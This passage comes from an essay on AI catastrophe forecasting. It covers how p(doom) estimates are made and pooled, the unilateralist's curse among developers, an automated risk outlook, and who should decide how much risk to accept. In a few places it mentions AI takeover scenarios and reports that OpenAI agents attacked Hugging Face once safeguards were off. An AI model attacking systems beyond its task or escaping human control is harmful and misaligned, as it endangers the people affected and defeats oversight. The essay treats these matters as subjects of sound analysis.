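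The trillion figure depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the forecasters answer different questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the chance variation cancels out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call exaggerated tail risks undetectable. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, when the true chance of each was one in a million, would expect about five to happen and almost certainly see none.

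Such a test would still use ordinary rare events, like floods or bank failures. It couldn't show whether the same person's judgement is reliable about superintelligence, so the objection that skill may not carry over is the stronger of the two.

### Limits on freedom that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They say the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts what people may do has to explain why, and if the reason is a probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. This matters most when a measure is expensive and burdens some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which developers release for others to download and use. The government would be asking people who benefit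 from these models to give them up because of a guess.

They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They grant that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but set this possibility aside because people use high estimates to argue for limiting freedom. The Wingspread statement instead puts the burden on those who propose an activity.

The argument works well against a ban justified only by a probability estimate. It is less convincing as a general case for leaving AI companies alone, because a reasonable person can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and a government that lets the companies continue exposes that person to whatever risk there is. The argument also doesn't apply to measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

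### What the numbers do in public debate

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) asks what these forecasts are supposed to achieve. People often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early 20th-century economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes, although his method wasn't especially good. Some forecasts do help people make decisions, but even an accurate one may not help enough. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

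An accurate p(doom) could be unhelpful to a government in the same way. Officials who knew the figure was 4% still wouldn't know whether to guard against an engineered virus or a system that escapes human control. They might not agree whether 4% is high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret just as vaguely.

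Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal (2026), who have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims in environmental debates, want people to examine how a catastrophe would happen. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that assessed ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI able to commandeer that much industry couldn't make more warheads. This is a good criticism of the study, but it doesn't make extinction less plausible, because fixing the inconsistency could mean counting nuclear war as a plausible cause too.

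They also point out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, given the agents impossible tasks and confined them poorly. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That is a reason to worry less about present products, and it is consistent with Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low.

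### Safeguards the sceptics support

None of these writers wants governments to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Narayanan still counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, and said he was glad that people were researching them.

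In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that governments spend far too little on protection from catastrophes. A 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year, and governments still didn't pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want researchers to study a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI agents might become able to take over the entire internet.

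Bloomberg's editors take a similar position in an editorial that The Korea Times published as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. They note that major reviews of the field have found no expert consensus behind the extinction scenarios, and blame the recent incidents mostly on poor oversight and engineering. They still want Congress to fund safety research and government testing, clarify who is liable for harm, and make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. The lack of consensus is less reassuring than the editors suggest, because experts don't agree that the scenarios are impossible either.

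Much of this resembles what someone who accepts Chappell's argument would support. The two groups are more likely to disagree about measures that are useful only if the risk is high. Vaccine stockpiles and secure software help against an engineered virus or a cyberattack, whoever is behind it. They would probably help much less against a superintelligent system that people couldn't switch off. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also be beneficial if the risk turns out to be high. A government that considers only the case where the risk is negligible could easily miss measures that are useful only if it is high.

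### Choosing without a number

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow the most advanced AI work. Suppose again that a five-year halt costs $6 trillion and that extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. If the halt removed half the risk, it would be worth its cost whenever the probability of extinction was above 0.15%. A government that rejects the halt is acting as if the probability is lower than that, or as if the halt would cost more or achieve less, though officials may never say which.

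Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If so, no probability would justify a halt, and they can reject one without a low p(doom). But their claim depends on a forecast of how a restriction would affect an unprecedented danger, and as Englander pointed out, they have no past frequencies or tested model for that either. They can still say that the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That would be a reason not to impose a halt, but it wouldn't show that a halt is more dangerous than continuing.

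Other sceptics also make rough estimates while rejecting precise ones. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). An article in the newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but warns against dismissing it completely, which implies that the risk is above zero. Véliz goes further by preferring estimates around 0.4% to much higher ones. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, her preference would be a strong reason not to take it.

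Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to state beliefs as numbers, but people can check only the forecasts of nearer events.

### Estimates that are too low

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. They also think estimates are inflated by the logarithmic score, a way of grading forecasts that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. This gives uncertain forecasters a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

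The selection effects are plausible, but the objection about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone thinks that 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. They can expect the best score if they report the average, about 2.8%, although three of the four values are lower. But a government making a one-off decision about a precaution should use the average anyway, so the incentive doesn't mislead it.

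An unreliable estimate can also be too low. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate. The median specialist put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers then ran the comparison and found that models already did.

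Doubts about the numbers aren't automatically a reason to worry less. If an estimate of 1% could be wrong by a factor of ten, and 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be correct, the average is about 5%.

The epidemic study also supplies figures for the point Hanania's reader made, that a low forecast may already allow for future regulation. When the same specialists assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, they lowered their forecast from 1.5% to 0.4%. If one of them thought there was an 80% chance that governments and companies would adopt both, that person's overall forecast would be about 0.6%, less than half the risk without the safeguards. The Delphi panel's estimates also fell when it assumed cost-effective measures, with the number of risks above 10% dropping from 18 to five, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic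 by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Forecasters could prevent misunderstandings by giving one figure with new regulation and another without it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that this is possible for AI. We can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, but AI companies make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. That makes it hard to imagine AI development with no safety work. It is easier to imagine development under today's laws, and a government deciding whether to pass a new law needs to compare the new law with those.

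### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of milestones and of AI's economic and social effects, which people can check against events. The Forecasting Research Institute now produces such forecasts alongside those of catastrophe. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO uses four AI models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO publishes the median. The institute updates the forecasts every week, according to its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

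The headline forecasts are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the launch figures with those of the LEAP experts, who answered similar questions in May and June 2026.

| Catastrophe and deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
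| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The institute argues that the models' forecasts deserve attention because one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. But success on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about human forecasters apply to the models too. The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

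Even close agreement between models would be weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the models gave a mean of 10.2% when asked a question from the AI Impacts survey, and that human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Models are trained on much of the same text, in which 10% is a familiar figure, so similar answers from dozens of them may be little stronger evidence than a single answer.

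AIRO also forecasts how much harm AI will cause through epidemics, cyberattacks and systems that act against their makers' intentions. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from these smaller losses, because we can observe them. Similarly, counting small asteroid impacts helps scientists estimate how often large ones occur.

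Extrapolating from smaller disasters works better for some kinds of AI catastrophe than for others. A person who uses AI to design a virus might kill thousands or hundreds of millions, depending partly on luck and on how well hospitals cope. Smaller attacks would therefore be some evidence about the chance of a larger one. Smaller incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of losing control of AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but only for present technology. A future system capable of taking over might also do no visible harm until it could succeed.

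AIRO's own figures show the same limitation. Less than a tenth of the risk it estimates through 2050 falls before the end of 2030. If the forecasts are right, most of the danger comes later, presumably from systems more capable than any we can observe now.

The institute tries to account for this by asking the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. On that assumption, their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. But models have been bad at such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the institute about a year earlier, in which models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

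The smaller forecasts can still show that people are underestimating some dangers. If cyberattacks and epidemics involving AI repeatedly cause more damage than AIRO predicts, we should raise our estimates of larger disasters of the same kind. If they cause less, that is some reason to worry less about misuse, but little reason to worry less about losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet.

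## The view that no single expert should decide

The Automated AI Risk Outlook publishes the median of four models' forecasts rather than selecting one model as correct. A government can treat human experts the same way, basing its policy on many estimates instead of following Yampolskiy's 99.9% or LeCun's 0.01% alone, however eminent either expert is. By the same reasoning, neither a developer that is sure its system is safe nor a single frightened researcher should decide the matter for everyone else.

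### The most alarming of ten estimates

An expert who gives a striking estimate of the risk gets more attention than one who gives an unremarkable estimate, so the public hears a lot from experts with extreme estimates. This would give a false picture of the risk even if experts as a group judged it well.

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 2% and ten experts estimate it independently, each with some error. Percentage points are a poor measure of these errors, since an estimate can be at most two points too low but up to 98 points too high. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 2% has log-odds of about −3.9.

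Suppose ten experts estimate a risk whose true value is 2%, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, so that they are as likely to err upwards as downwards. An error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.5, so roughly two-thirds of experts would answer between 0.5% and 8%. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lie, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations from the centre. We should therefore expect the most pessimistic expert to say about 17%, more than eight times the true figure, and the most optimistic to say about 0.2%, a tenth of it, even though all ten are honest and unbiased.

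The extremes move further apart as the group grows. With a hundred experts, we should expect the most pessimistic to say about 47%. A journalist who quoted only that expert would report nearly even odds, while a lobbyist who quoted only the least worried would report a chance close to zero. Real answers are more scattered than in this example. A bell curve fitted to the AI Impacts quartiles of 1% and 25% would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log-odds.

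In the example, experts disagree only because of error. A real expert may hold the most extreme view because they know something the others don't. But holding that view isn't evidence that they do, because someone would hold it even if no expert knew more than the rest.

### Three ways to combine estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The most familiar rule is the mean. The median is the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two. The geometric mean of odds converts each of n probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the log-odds and converting the average back into a probability.

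The table shows the result of each rule when five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, first with all five and then with each one left out in turn.

| Estimates pooled | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Without the 50% | 4.0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Without the 0.1% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The rule used to combine the experts' estimates can determine the policy. The precaution discussed earlier was worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. With all five experts, the mean is above 5%, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability below 5%, and the median is exactly 5%. Without the most worried expert, all three rules give a probability below 5%. A government should choose the rule before it sees the estimates if it wants to avoid picking the answer it prefers.

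Each rule also gives somebody unusual influence. The mean depends heavily on the expert at 50%, who supplies 10 of its 13.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the least worried expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be about 13.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.9%. If that expert said exactly 0%, it would fall to zero, whatever everyone else thought. The median is less sensitive to extreme estimates at either end, but it doesn't reflect how extreme they are. The expert at 50% could move to 99% without changing it.

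In the example of the ten experts, the median and the geometric mean of odds would both usually be close to the true 2%. The mean would average about 4.8%, because an error that raises the odds by some factor adds more percentage points than an error that lowers them by the same factor takes away. Some evidence from ordinary yes-or-no questions supports the same ranking. A commenter on the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that the median and the average of log-odds had consistently beaten the mean on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

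A pooled figure may be one that nobody believes. Pooling LeCun's estimate of 0.01% with Yampolskiy's 99.9% gives 50% by the mean and 24% by the geometric mean of odds, and both men would reject both numbers. Pooling also doesn't turn guesses into measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves", and this applies to an average of them too.

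### When the most worried expert may be right

Discounting the expert at 50% is harder to defend if the five experts hold rival theories of how AI will behave, one of them correct, than if they are making random errors around a shared view. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes such a case, in which one expert gives reliable probabilities, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is reliable. If each expert is equally likely to be the reliable one, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their probabilities, 13.2%.

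Expected loss is also proportional to the mean probability. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, a mean of 13.2% gives an expected loss of 132 units. The most worried expert's 50% estimate, with a one-fifth weight, contributes 100 of those units. At that weight, it also keeps the mean at 10% or higher, even if the other four experts say that catastrophe is impossible.

Someone who wants to reject the precaution with the 5% threshold has to cut the most worried expert's weight to about 2% or less. The other four experts average 4.0%, and if that average stays the same, any larger weight keeps the pool above 5%. A demonstrated mistake in that expert's argument might justify so little weight, but being outnumbered four to one does not.

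This reply is persuasive for AI because the leading researchers do seem to hold rival theories. Hinton and LeCun disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, and averaging their log-odds as if they differed only through measurement error would hide that. But the reply doesn't justify adopting the most worried expert's 50%, because it gives that expert only a share of the decision. The pooled estimate of 13.2% is much closer to the second most worried expert's 10%.

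Another objection in the post is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter proposed scaling the probabilities up to total 100%. The post's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

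The mean can also be badly wrong. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket seem worth buying. A reply described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will be infected within a year by a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

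No pooling rule can distinguish these two cases, because the ten numbers are the same in both. We have to ask how the tenth person arrived at theirs. So an AI expert who says 50% should have to give reasons, and critics who want to leave that figure out should have to answer those reasons.

### When anyone can act alone

One person's estimate can determine what happens to everyone, even if nobody else believes it, when that person can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered groups in which every member wants what is best for all and any member can start a project that affects all of them. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile. This leads to the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful projects go ahead too often.

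Suppose each of a group's N members has a probability q of wrongly judging a harmful project to be beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the members' errors, q is about 16%. The chance that somebody starts the project is then about 50% with four members and about 82% with ten. A larger group's average judgement is closer to the truth, but somebody in the group is more likely to act on a mistaken judgement.

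One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits there and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse works in the opposite direction when any member can stop a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

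Both problems appear if the ten experts from the earlier example, where the true risk is 2%, each run an AI company. Suppose a new system is worth building only if the risk is below 1%, so nobody should build it. If each expert can act alone, there is about a 98% chance that at least one puts the risk below 1% and builds it. Now suppose the system is worth building at any risk up to 5%, so they should build it, but each expert has a veto. There is about a 95% chance that at least one puts the risk above 5% and blocks it.

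AI development today is much closer to the first case. A company with enough money and computing power can generally train a more capable system without its competitors' agreement, and those competitors would share the consequences if the system got out of control. The objection to letting the most frightened researcher set policy for everyone also applies to letting the most confident developer do so. Developers' commercial motives, which the model leaves out, make the problem worse.

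The developer who goes ahead need not be optimistic about AI in general. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to the race to build AGI and finds that fear can speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance, and that whichever of them is ahead will certainly build. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, getting there first reduces the expected loss by 100. If it would mean a loss of 2,000, the reduction is 200. The more a developer dreads a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry, provided it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. The rival may be reasoning the same way, but at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer.

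Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, seems to have reasoned like this. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

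### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, two of which apply in sequence. Members of a group can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't, each can correct their own estimate as careful bidders do at an auction. The winner is usually the person who most overestimated what the item was worth, so a careful bidder offers less than their own estimate. A developer should likewise ask why it is willing to proceed when others who could do so have declined. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if the project looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the error in a single estimate.

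The last remedy is to let the group decide. A member can still believe the others are wrong but accept the result. A majority vote works well in the model because the result follows the median estimate, which one extreme opinion can't move much. A large group of biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing.

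A vote among AI developers would be less reliable than this suggests, because people who think a technology is too dangerous to build tend not to acquire the means to build it. The vote would therefore leave out many of the people most likely to say no. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it. They also ask whether a country that refuses to be bound by the result should have a vote at all. This matters for AI because a developer could join the discussion and then build anyway.

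*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that deferring to the group would have been a disaster in the past. It cites people who did good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't, and accept that following their principle might not have improved history overall. They suggest that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, and that some unilateral action made up for this.

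The historical examples are good evidence against a general rule of conformity, but they are weaker evidence about AI. If Semmelweis had been wrong, hospitals could have gone back to their old habits, but if a developer is wrong about a system that escapes human control, the mistake may be impossible to correct. A commenter on the reply recommended that people think for themselves and act together, since a group can learn little from members who have all adopted its opinion. Coxon's public warning is compatible with that advice because he said what he believed and left others to decide what to do, whereas a developer who trains a dangerous system makes that decision for them.

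### Who counts as an expert

A pooled estimate depends on who is included, so whoever chooses the panel can change the result as much as any expert on it. Adding a second person at 50% to the five experts above raises the mean from 13.2% to 19.4%. Adding ten people at 0.1% instead lowers it to 4.5%.

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such a wide range of estimates. He starts from a chart of expert estimates from 2022, which he found in an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how an outsider might assess p(doom). The estimates ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many people answered between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. Hanania thinks outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but he sees no consensus here. If the spread were perfectly even on that scale, the median would be 3.2% and the mean 14.5%, so an outsider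 who deferred to the experts would still have to choose between quite different figures.

It is also unclear which field the experts should come from. Cantrill (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Fool's Expertise* that people who understand language models are claiming authority over subjects they don't know. His example is Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists, which he blames on Hinton's ignorance of what radiologists do. A catastrophe usually involves a long chain of causes in several fields, and someone who understands one link doesn't necessarily understand the others. He points out that American transport accident investigators send teams with many kinds of expertise for this reason. If the fear is that AI will create a new virus, he wants to hear from people who make viruses.

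Cantrill is right that an AI researcher's p(doom) usually relies on some judgments about biology or military strategy, which are outside the researcher's expertise. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile system will appear, and a biologist gives such a system a 2% chance of killing everyone with a virus. The chance of extinction by that route is then 1%. The researcher's 50% leaves out most of the question because it doesn't address whether the system could kill everyone. But the 2% covers only one route, and a system that failed with a virus might try something else.

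Cantrill recommends the RAND study of extinction that the Breakthrough Journal writers criticised. Its researchers consulted 11 of RAND's own specialists, including six in biotechnology and two in nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out AI experts. To avoid predicting how AI would develop, they asked what abilities a system would need to cause extinction. The answer is useful, but it doesn't show whether a future system will have those abilities. Cantrill goes too far when he gives RAND's analysis much more weight than the forecasts of AI researchers, because the two groups are answering different parts of the question.

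Cantrill's rule also applies to sceptics. A biologist who says that AI will never design a dangerous virus is making a prediction about AI, and the typical respondent in the epidemic survey had underestimated how soon models would match expert virologists. Alexander makes a similar complaint in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, saying that Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted at each generation since 2019 that OpenAI's models would get much more intelligent. Cantrill is himself judging from outside the field when he expresses confidence in the safeguards on nuclear weapons.

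Economists also have a claim to be heard, since many forecasts of catastrophe assume that AI will transform the world very quickly. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham that separates AI insiders' forecasts of AI's economic impact from those of economists. The two groups have disagreed for several years, and neither has persuaded the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found that general forecasters disagree with specialists too. If a government polled only one of these groups, its choice of group would largely determine the answer it got.

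A sensible panel would ask each specialist about the part of the chain of events they know and then combine the answers. This should work reasonably well for viruses, power grids and nuclear weapons, where people have decades of experience. It works least well for whether people could keep control of an AI more capable than themselves. Nobody has done that, so everyone who answers is to some extent speaking outside their expertise.

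### Errors that colleagues share

Combining estimates removes only the errors that differ from one expert to the next. If the ten experts from the first example err independently, the average of their log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.5/√10, or about 0.47. That corresponds to a pooled estimate between about 1.3% and 3.2% most of the time. Now suppose the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, perhaps because they trained in the same places and read the same authors. The variance of the average is then

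σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of one expert's error and n is the number of experts. The standard deviation of the average rises to about 1.1, and the likely range widens to between 0.7% and 5.8%. Ten such experts are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones. Ten thousand of them would be no better than two.

The experts would also agree more closely than independent experts would, because they share part of their error. Close agreement within one community can therefore make its estimates look more reliable than they are.

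In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) suspects that the higher estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, have been raised because some arguments are more likely than others to be discovered and passed on. If a hundred clever people spend years looking for ways that AI could kill everyone and only a few look for reasons why it couldn't, the published arguments will be lopsided even if each is honest. Someone who reads them all with an open mind will end up too worried. Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. He still considers the risk important, but he objects to people treating doom as all but certain.

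Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, makes the point more harshly, describing the Bay Area groups who warn about AI as a "millenarian death cult" that uses charts and simulations to look objective. That may explain how a belief spreads, but it doesn't show where the belief is mistaken, because people can also share a correct belief for social reasons.

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that many people who work on AI safety have converged on the same expectations: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. But he says it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take these expectations seriously. Their records are a reason to keep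 such people in the pool of experts, though because their views have converged, there is also reason to count a hundred of them as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

Agreement should count for more when people reach it independently. *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines two experts who both start at 10% and find independent evidence that moves each of them to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so the combined evidence multiplies them by nine, which gives 50%. That is higher than either expert's estimate, and every rule in the table would miss it. If independent evidence had instead moved both experts from 50% down to 25%, the right answer would be 10%. If two colleagues reached 25% by reading the same paper, the right answer would be only 25%. Surveys of AI researchers would be more useful if they recorded what each person thought before and what changed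 their mind.

### Financial interest

Many of the people who know most about AI also earn a living from it. Cantrill wrote his essay after hearing an interview in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, played down the danger. Cantrill found Huang's answers mostly reasonable. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a halt to advanced AI would cost it a lot. The institutions that warn about AI have interests too. Recht published his attack in what he called p(doom) week, held to "celebrate the Anthropic IPO", the company's first public sale of shares.

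A vested interest matters if the person would have said the same thing whatever the truth was. Suppose an executive would call AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. He may well be right, but hearing him call it safe should only lower a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 9.5%.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic benefits from talk of extinction. Such talk may make a company's product seem powerful and the company seem responsible, or it may frighten investors and invite regulation. An employee like Hubinger who says that his employer's technology could kill everyone might therefore be helping the company or harming it. When we can't tell which, the company's interest is a reason to be less confident in what he says, but not a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

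Commentators outside the industry can also have financial ties to it. A company called Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post and used it to recruit engineers, describing AI alignment as perhaps the most important issue of our time. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few panel members who have built an advanced model. A government can ask members to disclose their interests and make sure those interests don't all favor the same conclusion. It can also rely less on members' estimates and more on reasons and test results that people with no stake in the industry can check.

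## The view that the public should decide how much risk to accept

People who hold this view say that those who would bear the risk of AI catastrophe should decide how much of it to accept. A panel of experts with no stake in the industry could tell a government how likely catastrophe is, but not how much risk to accept. Suppose two people both put the chance at 2% and expect AI to cure many diseases. One has a fatal illness and thinks the gamble is worth taking, while the other has small children and doesn't. Neither has made a factual mistake, so a better forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement.

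At present, the public mostly doesn't decide how much AI risk to accept. Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in Washington in September 2026 that the public "has had virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. He said that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions.

### Estimating a risk and accepting one

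For other dangers, governments already separate estimating the risk from deciding how much of it to accept. After a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 1988 on how much risk is tolerable. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial site should impose on any member of the public. Even that is tolerable only if the site brings benefits and its operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the danger. Engineers can use their expertise to estimate whether a plant meets the limit, but not to determine what the limit should be.

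Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. An estimate of 1% within the decade would still be ten times the limit, so a country that applied the limit to AI would not need to settle which of the two estimates was right. The dispute with the firmest sceptics would remain, because an estimate of 0.01% within the decade would be well under the limit. A country might also choose a looser limit for AI than for a power station because it expected greater benefits from AI.

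The action threshold, C/(rL), also involves both facts and values. How likely catastrophe is and how much a precaution would reduce the risk (r) are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. The cost C and the loss L depend partly on values, such as how much a delayed cure matters compared with the survival of humanity, and computer scientists have no special authority on those.

The division of labour breaks down when the experts disagree, because a government that has a limit must still choose whose estimate to compare with it. Supporters of this view can reply that the public should make that choice too. Whether to act on the average estimate or the highest reasonable one is mostly a question of how cautious to be, and so is who should carry the burden of proof.

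### Why experts and the public rank dangers differently

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying how people judge risks. They asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

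The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups used the word "risk" more broadly. They estimated that nuclear power would kill very few people in an average year, but still ranked it as the greatest risk. They expected a disastrous year to be far worse than an average one.

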